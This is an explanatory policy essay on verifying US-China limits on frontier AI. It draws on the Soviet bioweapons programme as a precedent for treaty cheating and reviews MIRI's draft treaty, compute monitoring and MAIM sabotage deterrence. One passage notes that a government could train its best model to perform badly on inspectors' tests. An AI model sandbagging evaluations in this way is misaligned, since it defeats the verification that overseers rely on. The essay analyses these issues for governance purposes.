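Even if the United States and China agreed on a ceiling for frontier AI, each would worry that the other might secretly break it. The Soviet Union signed a worldwide ban on biological weapons in 1972 while expanding its own programme behind a civilian front. This is the strongest precedent for the fear that an autocracy would sign an AI agreement and cheat.

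### A ban without inspections

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. Over the next three years the country destroyed its whole stockpile but continued defensive research, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) notes that both superpowers had advanced biological weapons by then. Nixon's decision was not conditional on the Soviet Union doing the same.

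Britain, which had already given up its own biological weapons, proposed a treaty. The British draft banned research and provided for on-site inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, according to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention forbids countries to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer such weapons. Governments signed it in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

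The Soviet Union opposed a separate treaty on biological weapons until 1971. At the end of that year, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the country's biological weapons programme, which dated from 1928. A few months later, the Soviet Union signed the Convention, which prohibited such programmes.

### Biopreparat

Much of the new work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that the Soviet government set up in the early 1970s, supposedly to develop medicines and other civilian products. The cover was believable because a factory can use the same equipment to make vaccines or weapons. Even many employees believed that the work was civilian or defensive. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, only about 30 of 4,200 employees were cleared to know about the offensive work.

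Estimates of the programme's size vary, and two of the three totals for its workforce come from the same person, Ken Alibek, who had been Biopreparat's first deputy director. He told Congress that more than 60,000 people had worked on biological weapons, and that he was responsible for about 32,000 employees and 40 facilities (Alibek (1999), in *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek*). Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* cites him for a total of 70,000, and gives Biopreparat some 40,000 employees, about 9,000 of them scientists and engineers. The fullest history of the programme, published by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas in 2012, puts the total at 65,000, according to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly. Leitenberg gives 40 to 50 sites for the whole programme, while *Bioweapons from Russia* counts 47 outside the armed forces alone.

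At least seven or eight of the sites were factories that could together have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year if war seemed likely. Alibek said the Soviet Union also stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of smallpox and plague.

The means of delivery were much less impressive. Leitenberg describes spray tanks for medium bombers and clusters of small bombs dropped from aircraft, neither of which could have reached any part of the United States except Alaska. He found no evidence of a biological warhead for long-range missiles. Carus (2014), reviewing the 2012 history, finds it hard to believe that such a large programme had such limited weapons. Russia still keeps the records secret, so outsiders cannot be sure.

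### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

Anthrax killed at least 68 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in April and May 1979, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American agencies suspected that a military laboratory had accidentally released spores. The Soviet explanation was still the subject of public meetings in the United States in 1988, according to a declassified intelligence memorandum (Einsel (1988), in *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak*).

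*The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979*, a 1994 study in the journal Science, finally traced the source to the military laboratory. Most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory to the edge of the city. Livestock had died farther along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. Contaminated meat would not have produced that pattern.

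This evidence came 15 years after the outbreak. Earlier proof of a leak might not have settled whether the Soviet Union had broken the Convention, because the treaty allows laboratories to keep dangerous bacteria for defensive research. Other countries had no right to inspect the site.

Soviet officials also hid the truth from one another. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested exchanging some information about Sverdlovsk with the United States. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict earlier Soviet denials, and the Foreign Ministry backed down the next day, according to internal documents published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010).

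### Defectors and failed inspections

Western governments learned the programme's true scale from Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in October 1989. The American and British ambassadors protested in Moscow in May 1990. That August, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, assured his American counterpart that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons.

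Leitenberg counts as many as 15 occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which senior American and British officials pressed Soviet leaders to end the programme. They did so privately, partly to avoid weakening Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, who was already losing power. When Western experts visited several sites in January 1991, their hosts hid what they could, but the experts left more suspicious than before.

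In 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that it had broken the Convention. Alibek defected to the United States later that year. In September, Russia agreed with the United States and Britain to allow visits to non-military sites at any time. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the three governments would also arrange inspections of one another's military sites, where inspectors could take samples and interview staff.

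American and British officials visited four Russian facilities in October 1993 and January 1994, according to a government answer in the UK Parliament. Russian negotiators then insisted on settling definitions and rules before any visits to military sites, and demanded access to American military laboratories abroad. The talks ended in 1996 with Russia's military institutes still closed to outsiders. Yeltsin had promised to dismiss the officers who ran the programme but never did. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that under Vladimir Putin, Russia went back to claiming that the Soviet programme had been purely defensive.

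American funding secured more access to former Soviet institutes than the treaty had. From 1994 to 1999 the United States allocated about $20 million for civilian research by former Soviet weapons scientists. The programme paid more than 2,200 people and gave Americans some access to more than 30 of about 50 non-military institutes, according to *Biological Weapons* (2000), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors. But the institutes badly needed money after the Soviet collapse, and research grants would be unlikely to persuade China, a far richer country, to open its data centres.

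### Why Moscow cheated

Many Soviet officials did not believe the United States had ended its biological weapons programme. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited former American weapons laboratories that were being converted for cancer research and complained that the tour was superficial. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told weapons scientists that the American programme continued. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officials must have known this was false but may not have told the people making decisions.

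The United States encouraged this disbelief. For more than a year after Nixon's announcement, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Moscow that a secret American programme still existed. The National Security Council and the CIA did not find out until early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of the year. Leitenberg concludes from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that the operation did not affect Moscow's decision. The Central Committee papers he consulted do not mention it, but they date from 1986 to 1992, so the omission is weak evidence about a decision made in 1971.

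Soviet scientists also had their own reasons to support the programme. Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed modern genetics for decades, and by 1970 Soviet biology was far behind. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up in genetic engineering. He reportedly said that the Party would not pay for ten new medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Leonid Brezhnev, then the Soviet leader, left most military decisions to the armed forces. Few people knew about the programme, so hardly anyone could object.

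The military also saw an opportunity, because if the United States had stopped its own programme, the Soviet Union could develop weapons against which its enemies had no defence. Zilinskas lists the high chance of keeping the programme secret among the factors behind the decision.

If the Soviet government kept its programme because it feared an American one, thorough access to American laboratories might have reassured it. But if it hoped to gain from being the only government with biological weapons, deterring it would have required a serious risk of getting caught.

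Gorbachev's record suggests that inspections can make a large difference, even with an autocracy. In 1987 he signed a treaty that required both superpowers to destroy their medium-range missiles and allowed on-site inspections. His government carried out that treaty while continuing to break the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections. But missiles are much easier to count than bacteria, so inspections might have worked less well for biological weapons.

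### What the ban achieved

The Convention did not stop the Soviet programme, and by the end of the 1980s at least half a dozen other countries had decided to develop biological weapons. But the Convention forced Moscow to hide its weapons, so Moscow could not use them openly to deter an attack. It also gave the United States and Britain legal grounds to demand an end to the programme. The Soviet Union began destroying its stockpile in late 1989 but continued to develop new weapons.

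The United States gained little military security by giving up its own biological weapons, since the Soviet Union expanded its programme. But it also lost little, because it could still threaten nuclear retaliation and Soviet biological weapons could hardly reach its territory. American forces in Europe, the European allies and China were more exposed. According to Zilinskas, the Soviet Union might have used biological weapons to kill survivors of a nuclear war, which would have been horrific but would hardly have made starting one more attractive.

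The case is also relevant to the argument that China would slow down if the United States did, because Chinese developers would have less American work to copy. Alibek said that the Soviet programme was about five years behind the American one when the United States stopped building biological weapons. Over the next two decades it became by far the most advanced in the world, partly because Western biologists continued to publish the civilian research on genetic engineering that Soviet scientists needed. A pause in American AI development might similarly do little to slow China if researchers kept publishing methods that Chinese developers could use.

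### American resistance to inspections

From 1995 to 2001, governments negotiated a protocol that would have added inspections to the Convention. In 2000 GAO still described the United States as seeking such provisions, but the United States rejected the draft the following year. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, says one reason was that the United States did not want to open its own programmes to international scrutiny.

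American officials also maintained that nobody could effectively monitor compliance with the Convention. Amy Smithson, an American specialist in biological weapons, disputed this before Congress in 2014. She cited a detailed monitoring plan by scientists from the US drug industry and the experience of UN weapons inspectors (Gluck (2014), in *Amy Smithson Testifies before Congress on Biological Weapon Threats*). The Convention still has no inspection system. Dando and Whitby (2025) think an effective system would probably need declarations, visits and inspections, but see little chance of rapid progress.

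The American refusal matters for AI because China would be unlikely to open its laboratories and data centres to foreign inspectors unless the United States did the same.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI has the same dual-use problem as biology. A company can use the same chips to improve a medical model or a cyberweapon, just as Biopreparat could use the same equipment to make vaccines or anthrax. In both fields, a few experts can also do the most sensitive work inside a larger organisation whose other employees know little about it.

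Frontier AI would be harder to hide than the Soviet programme in one respect, because large training runs need tens of thousands of advanced chips, which only a few companies make. Governments could track many of these chips from the factory to the data centre, although smuggling would leave gaps. The Soviet programme had no comparable supply of scarce parts to track, since bacteria multiply and a weapons programme can start from a small sample.

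Size alone would not expose a violation, though. The Soviet Union was able to hide a programme with tens of thousands of employees and dozens of sites because the buildings had plausible civilian uses. Inspectors would need to know both how many chips a data centre had and what they were being used for.

Governments also could not safely wait for a defector to reveal a secret AI project. Pasechnik defected 14 years after the Convention came into force. If Biopreparat had about 9,000 scientists and engineers throughout that time, this was one major defection in about 126,000 person-years. At the same rate, a secret AI project with 1,000 researchers would have one defection about every 126 years. A rate based on a single defection is very uncertain, and Chinese AI researchers can travel and change jobs far more easily than Soviet weapons scientists could. But China is only six to nine months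 behind, so even a two-year delay in discovering a secret project could be too long.

Frontier AI also brings in money quickly, while biological weapons had no legitimate market. A government that stopped AI development would therefore give up more and be more tempted to cheat. But companies can earn most of that money only by letting customers use their models, which also lets outsiders test them. A government could avoid such tests by keeping its best model for military use or for research on the next one.

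The United States could tolerate the lack of inspections in the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention because Soviet cheating was unlikely to decide a war. It could also accept some risk of Chinese cheating on an AI agreement if a secret lead in AI would bring only a modest advantage. But if such a lead would be decisive, as Aschenbrenner believes, an AI agreement that relied on trust would be far more dangerous than the convention was.

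## Draft treaties and threats of sabotage

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so its members have to trust each other. Several groups have drafted AI treaties that would rely on inspections. Other writers doubt that rival powers would sign such a treaty, and expect them to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead.

### The 2025 call for a ban

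In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. Unlike the 2023 letter, it does not cover weaker models and sets no end date. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe.

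The Chinese signatories included Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Both had already supported specific limits. In March 2024 they joined Bengio and other Western scientists in a statement issued in Beijing that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. That year they also wrote an article in Science with Bengio, Hinton and the Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan, urging governments to be ready to halt development if models showed worrying abilities. Xi praised Yao in a public letter in 2024, but neither Yao nor Zhang speaks for the government.

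The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objected to the statement on the grounds that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It cited Alibaba's plans, announced before the statement appeared, to pursue superintelligence and invest $53 billion. Those plans show what one Chinese company wants, but not how Beijing would respond to a mutual ban. The statement does not propose that the United States stop alone, though it also does not explain how anyone would enforce a ban.

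### A draft with numbers

Some earlier proposals did address enforcement. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, using principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposed hard caps on the computing power used to train models and to run them, with part of the enforcement built into the chips.

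The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if developers build it with present methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set these limits on training:

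| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve in writing |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |

The draft also bans using more than 10²³ calculations to train an existing model further. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ to train V3, and the largest Chinese training runs have used about 20 times the draft's limit for new models. The treaty would forbid both countries from repeating training runs they have already done, although they could keep using their existing models. MIRI cites as a precedent the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the great powers scrap dozens of warships.

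Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Governments would have 120 days to submit a register of these chips, with serial numbers where available, and would have to update it at least every 90 days. They would need approval and 14 days' notice to move chips. Companies could still own their chips and use them for permitted work.

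These limits would weaken as researchers found better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in five years a developer could do with 10²⁴ calculations what now takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ (3⁵ = 243). That larger number is 12 times what the largest Chinese training runs have used. The draft therefore also restricts research on better general-purpose training methods, on training across scattered sites, and on AI chips and their manufacture. Work on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

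The restrictions might last for decades. MIRI would lift them only after researchers had worked out how to control superintelligence and governments had dealt with other dangers, such as extreme concentrations of power.

### Why China or the United States might sign

The draft offers China much that Amodei's plan does not. China and the United States would be the first two members of the governing council, each with a veto. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, so China would regain access to chips that Washington now restricts. A halt at the same level would also end America's effort to widen its lead.

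But the treaty would hurt China's chip industry. Sales of chipmaking machines would need the council's unanimous approval, so Washington could keep blocking them. The limits on chip research could also leave Huawei a generation behind Nvidia for as long as the treaty lasted. Beijing has spent more than ten years trying to escape that position, so it might find these terms harder to accept than the limit on training.

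MIRI acknowledges that the United States would give up its lead in AI under a treaty. American companies would also lose the profits they expect from better models. MIRI accepts that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree, but expects this to change if leaders come to believe that superintelligence could kill everyone. That situation would be close to the high-risk case in the worked example, where each country prefers to hold back anyway. A treaty would then mainly reassure each government that the other had reached the same conclusion.

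The draft is also weak against cheating by either of the two main powers. A member could request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, but the council would have to approve it unanimously. While the council consisted of the United States and China, either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country cannot refuse such an inspection, though no member has ever requested one. Under MIRI's draft, a refusal would arouse suspicion but could also keep the evidence hidden.

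To leave the treaty, a country would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over its large groups of chips or make them permanently unusable. It is hard to imagine Washington or Beijing doing this after deciding that the treaty no longer served its interests. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear bomb despite the threat of sanctions.

MIRI suggests building up to the full treaty in stages. The two governments would begin by promising, for example, not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or banks. Later they would open secure channels between officials and warn each other before very large training runs. The incident channel they agreed on in September 2026 resembles one of these early steps, but neither government has committed to the rest.

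### Countries that stay out

MIRI estimates that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but other countries did not, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Both are rough guesses about the time needed to reach today's frontier, and they exclude the further time needed to build superintelligence.

Companies or state-backed institutes in France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates already train general-purpose models. Hardware would not stop them breaking the treaty's limit, because on MIRI's assumptions 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ calculations in just over a day. To surpass today's best models, they would need many more chips and more experience.

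Members would therefore refuse to sell AI chips and chipmaking machines to countries outside the treaty. Even ordinary advanced chips, such as those in phones, would need authorisation. These controls could work only if Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, the other main suppliers, took part. China does not recognise Taiwan as a state, so MIRI suggests that Taiwan accept inspections without signing, as it does for its nuclear facilities.

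Countries that joined could keep using AI chips under supervision, but that may not satisfy those hoping to build their own AI industries. Sinha notes in The New Indian Express that every measure Amodei proposes for slowing China would also slow countries further behind, such as India. A permanent American and Chinese veto would give such countries another reason to object.

If a country carried on regardless, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage its project or attack its data centres. Other members would promise not to retaliate. MIRI's precedents include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so these cases are weak evidence of what would happen if a member attacked a data centre in China or the United States.

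### What outsiders can see

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide inspectors' work into stopping misuse of registered chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the computing power needed for dangerous AI falls, because small data centres look like ordinary buildings. Satellites reliably find sites that use more than ten megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s.

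The table combines this estimate with MIRI's figures for how quickly a cluster could reach the banned level and how soon governments might register it.

| H100s in the cluster | Approximate power | Time to reach 10²⁴ calculations | Visible to satellites? | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 hours | Yes | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours | Yes | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | Sometimes | Day 10 |
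| 100 | 100 kW | 117 days | No | Day 100 |
| 16 | 16 kW | 2 years | No | Year 2 |

A country could therefore break the limit at a site that satellites might miss. But a model trained with 10²⁴ calculations would be weak by current standards. On the same assumptions, a run of 10²⁶ would take 1,000 chips more than three years and 10,000 chips about four months. With today's methods, a secret project to compete at the frontier would need either a site large enough to see or many small sites linked together. MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research on training across scattered sites to keep such linking difficult.

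Sales records help to find chips that satellites miss. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Smuggled chips are harder to trace. MIRI estimates that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. If a register missed even 10,000 of these, China could train one large model in secret.

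Finding a data centre does not reveal what it is being used for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. No published study has measured how often monitoring power use would raise a false alarm. Inspectors inside the data centre could learn more by attaching sensors to the machines or rerunning part of a declared task to see whether the results match.

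They could also slow the cables between chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses such limits in depth. Chips must exchange far more data to train a large model than to answer users' questions, so slow cables can hinder training while still allowing the chips to answer questions.

### Research ideas

Research into new AI methods leaves much less evidence than large data centres do. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis finding that researchers had developed about half of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. MIRI's draft treaty would not require anyone to register a cluster that small.

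Some ideas that work on eight chips fail on thousands, and developers usually need bigger experiments to find out which. Those experiments would be easier to detect. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, so inspectors could also interview many of them.

Scher lists 28 possible measures, including placing auditors inside companies, using AI to review research code and running sting operations. Governments could offer informants money and asylum. The American financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But an American official who offered Chinese researchers money and asylum would look much like a spy recruiter, and Beijing might refuse to allow such offers.

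Even an imperfectly enforced ban could slow research, because most companies and investors avoid illegal work. Scher guesses that a ban would cut research on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level. If progress fell in proportion, a 90 per cent cut would reduce the improvement in methods over five years from 243-fold (3^5) to 1.7-fold (3^0.5). But the guess is speculative and applies poorly to a secret state project, whose staff would not be breaking their own government's rules.

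### Checking a speed limit on self-improvement

A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder to check than a ban on large training runs. When an AI system does research, it writes code and proposes experiments, much as it does for ordinary customers. Slow cables would not prevent AI research of this kind. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that an existing one is not doing dangerous work.

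Inspectors could try to measure the results instead. Suppose a treaty allowed AI ability to double every eight months, but one country doubled it every four. After t months its best model would be 2^(t/8) times as capable as the treaty allowed. If tests could detect only an excess of 30 per cent or more, inspectors would notice after about three months. That might be soon enough for a country with a lead of six to nine months, but only if inspectors tested the other side's best unreleased model. A government could show them a weaker one or train its best model to perform badly on the tests.

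Sinha compares the problem to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance, but allowed them underground. An AI treaty on the same principle would begin with large training runs and leave out the speed of self-improvement.

The growing use of AI in research also makes any ban on research harder to check. Scher points out that AI systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers. But constantly monitoring an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring a person that way.

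### How ready the methods are

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six methods of checking an agreement on large-scale AI work. Three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence services. Governments could start using these with little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work against a state determined to cheat. The other three use security features in the chips, devices that record traffic between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. Developers could probably get around these until engineers solve several problems.

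Engineers might need two to five years to develop features that could resist a foreign government, according to a 2024 estimate that MIRI cites. Less secure versions might take only months. MIRI is optimistic that engineers could add the features to existing chips within another one or two years if governments already knew where the chips were.

Recent experiments are small. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines whether the electric current a chip draws can confirm the owner's account of what the chip is doing, including when training is hidden among ordinary requests. The measurements come from one type of chip, Nvidia's H200. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data entering and leaving a cluster. Inspectors would still have to decide whether the recorded work was allowed.

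The largest burden may be unused chips rather than inspections. MIRI's draft requires operators to turn chips off if inspectors cannot be sure how they are being used. If the treaty took effect before the monitoring equipment was ready, this rule could shut down much of the computing power that hospitals and businesses rely on. Inspectors stationed in data centres might prevent that, but both governments would have to trust them near military and commercial secrets.

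Governments could test some verification methods on chip exports now. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests, for example, that an auditor direct a live video tour of a foreign data centre to confirm that the chips are there. American sales of H200s to China would be an obvious test case. A successful test would show that inspectors can find chips, but someone would still have to punish a buyer who broke the rules.

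### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how rivals might restrain each other without a treaty. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI; and Eric Schmidt, who had rejected a pause in 2023 because it would benefit China. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

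Under MAIM, a government watches for signs that a rival is close to AI powerful enough to dominate other countries. If it finds them, it can threaten to disrupt the project. It might begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and finally attack the data centres physically. A rival that expects this has little reason to start such a project. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest making the threat more stable by agreeing in advance on how a conflict might escalate and by building data centres away from cities.

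The threat works only if the rival believes it. Suppose a government puts the chance that a rival's project will bring lasting dominance at 20 per cent, and counts that outcome as a loss of 100. Suppose sabotage would stop the project but has a 5 per cent chance of starting a war, which the government counts as a loss of 1,000. The expected loss is 20 from waiting and 50 from sabotage, so the government should wait, and the rival can safely continue. If the chance of dominance rises to 60 per cent, the expected loss from waiting rises to 60, and sabotage becomes the better choice. On these numbers, the threat is believable only late in the project, when there may be little time left to act.

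### Objections and replies

A nuclear attack is easy to recognise, but AI improves in small steps. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats fully automated AI research as a particular danger because it could produce superintelligence quickly. But this is not an exact limit, since AI systems already do part of the work of building their successors, and two governments could disagree for months about when that work had become fully automated.

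The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, writing in the magazine AI Frontiers in August 2025, doubted that governments could observe a rival's progress well enough to act in time, because computing power is a poor guide to an AI system's abilities and important work may be spread across many places. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied there that deterrence was still the best option. They argued that governments can learn a great deal by spying on AI companies, whose security is weak. That may be true of today's companies, but a project that moved into a military laboratory would be much harder to watch.

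Sabotage may also delay a project without ending it. Attackers can destroy a data centre, but copies of the model may survive elsewhere, and the researchers keep their knowledge. A rival that suspected sabotage could blame its enemy for an ordinary technical failure.

*Superintelligence Strategy* says it is describing pressures that may soon exist, not recommending attacks. It argues that managing these pressures carefully could discourage dangerous projects and prevent escalation. *Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, is less confident. It argues that if countries protected their projects against cyberattacks and other sabotage, only missile attacks would remain a credible threat, so better protection against hackers could make a crisis more dangerous.

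In March 2025, RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons. In the Cold War, each superpower threatened to retaliate if the other attacked, but MAIM depends on a country's willingness to strike first, against a project that has not yet harmed anyone. Each superpower also avoided war because it could not destroy all the other's weapons, whereas MAIM assumes that each country can disable the other's AI. A government that thought it was about to lose that ability would be under pressure to attack early.

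### Who would be deterred

Because American companies are ahead, they would probably be the first to build something a rival wanted to sabotage. MAIM would therefore restrain the United States before it restrained China. The US government could slow down, but it could also hide or fortify its data centres. Officials who believe that the first country to build superintelligence will win everything might prefer to risk sabotage.

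China would threaten sabotage only if its leaders believed superintelligence was close. Public evidence suggests they worry more about chips, cyberattacks and political control. If they do not expect an American breakthrough to be decisive, they have little reason to risk a war to stop one.

The United States would have the opposite problem in deterring China. Bessent's statement that nothing else would matter if China pulled away could make an American threat believable. But a Chinese project six to nine months behind would be copying abilities that American companies already had. Washington would find it hard to justify an attack on those grounds, and Beijing would probably see such a threat as another attempt to keep it behind.

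The statements that Yao and Zhang signed call for limits that apply to everyone, not for sabotage. Liu Chong's proposal that Washington and Beijing agree on when to halt training would give MAIM the clear line it lacks, so a government that crossed it would know what it was risking. However, the two governments would need much of the same monitoring whether they enforced that line by threats or by treaty.
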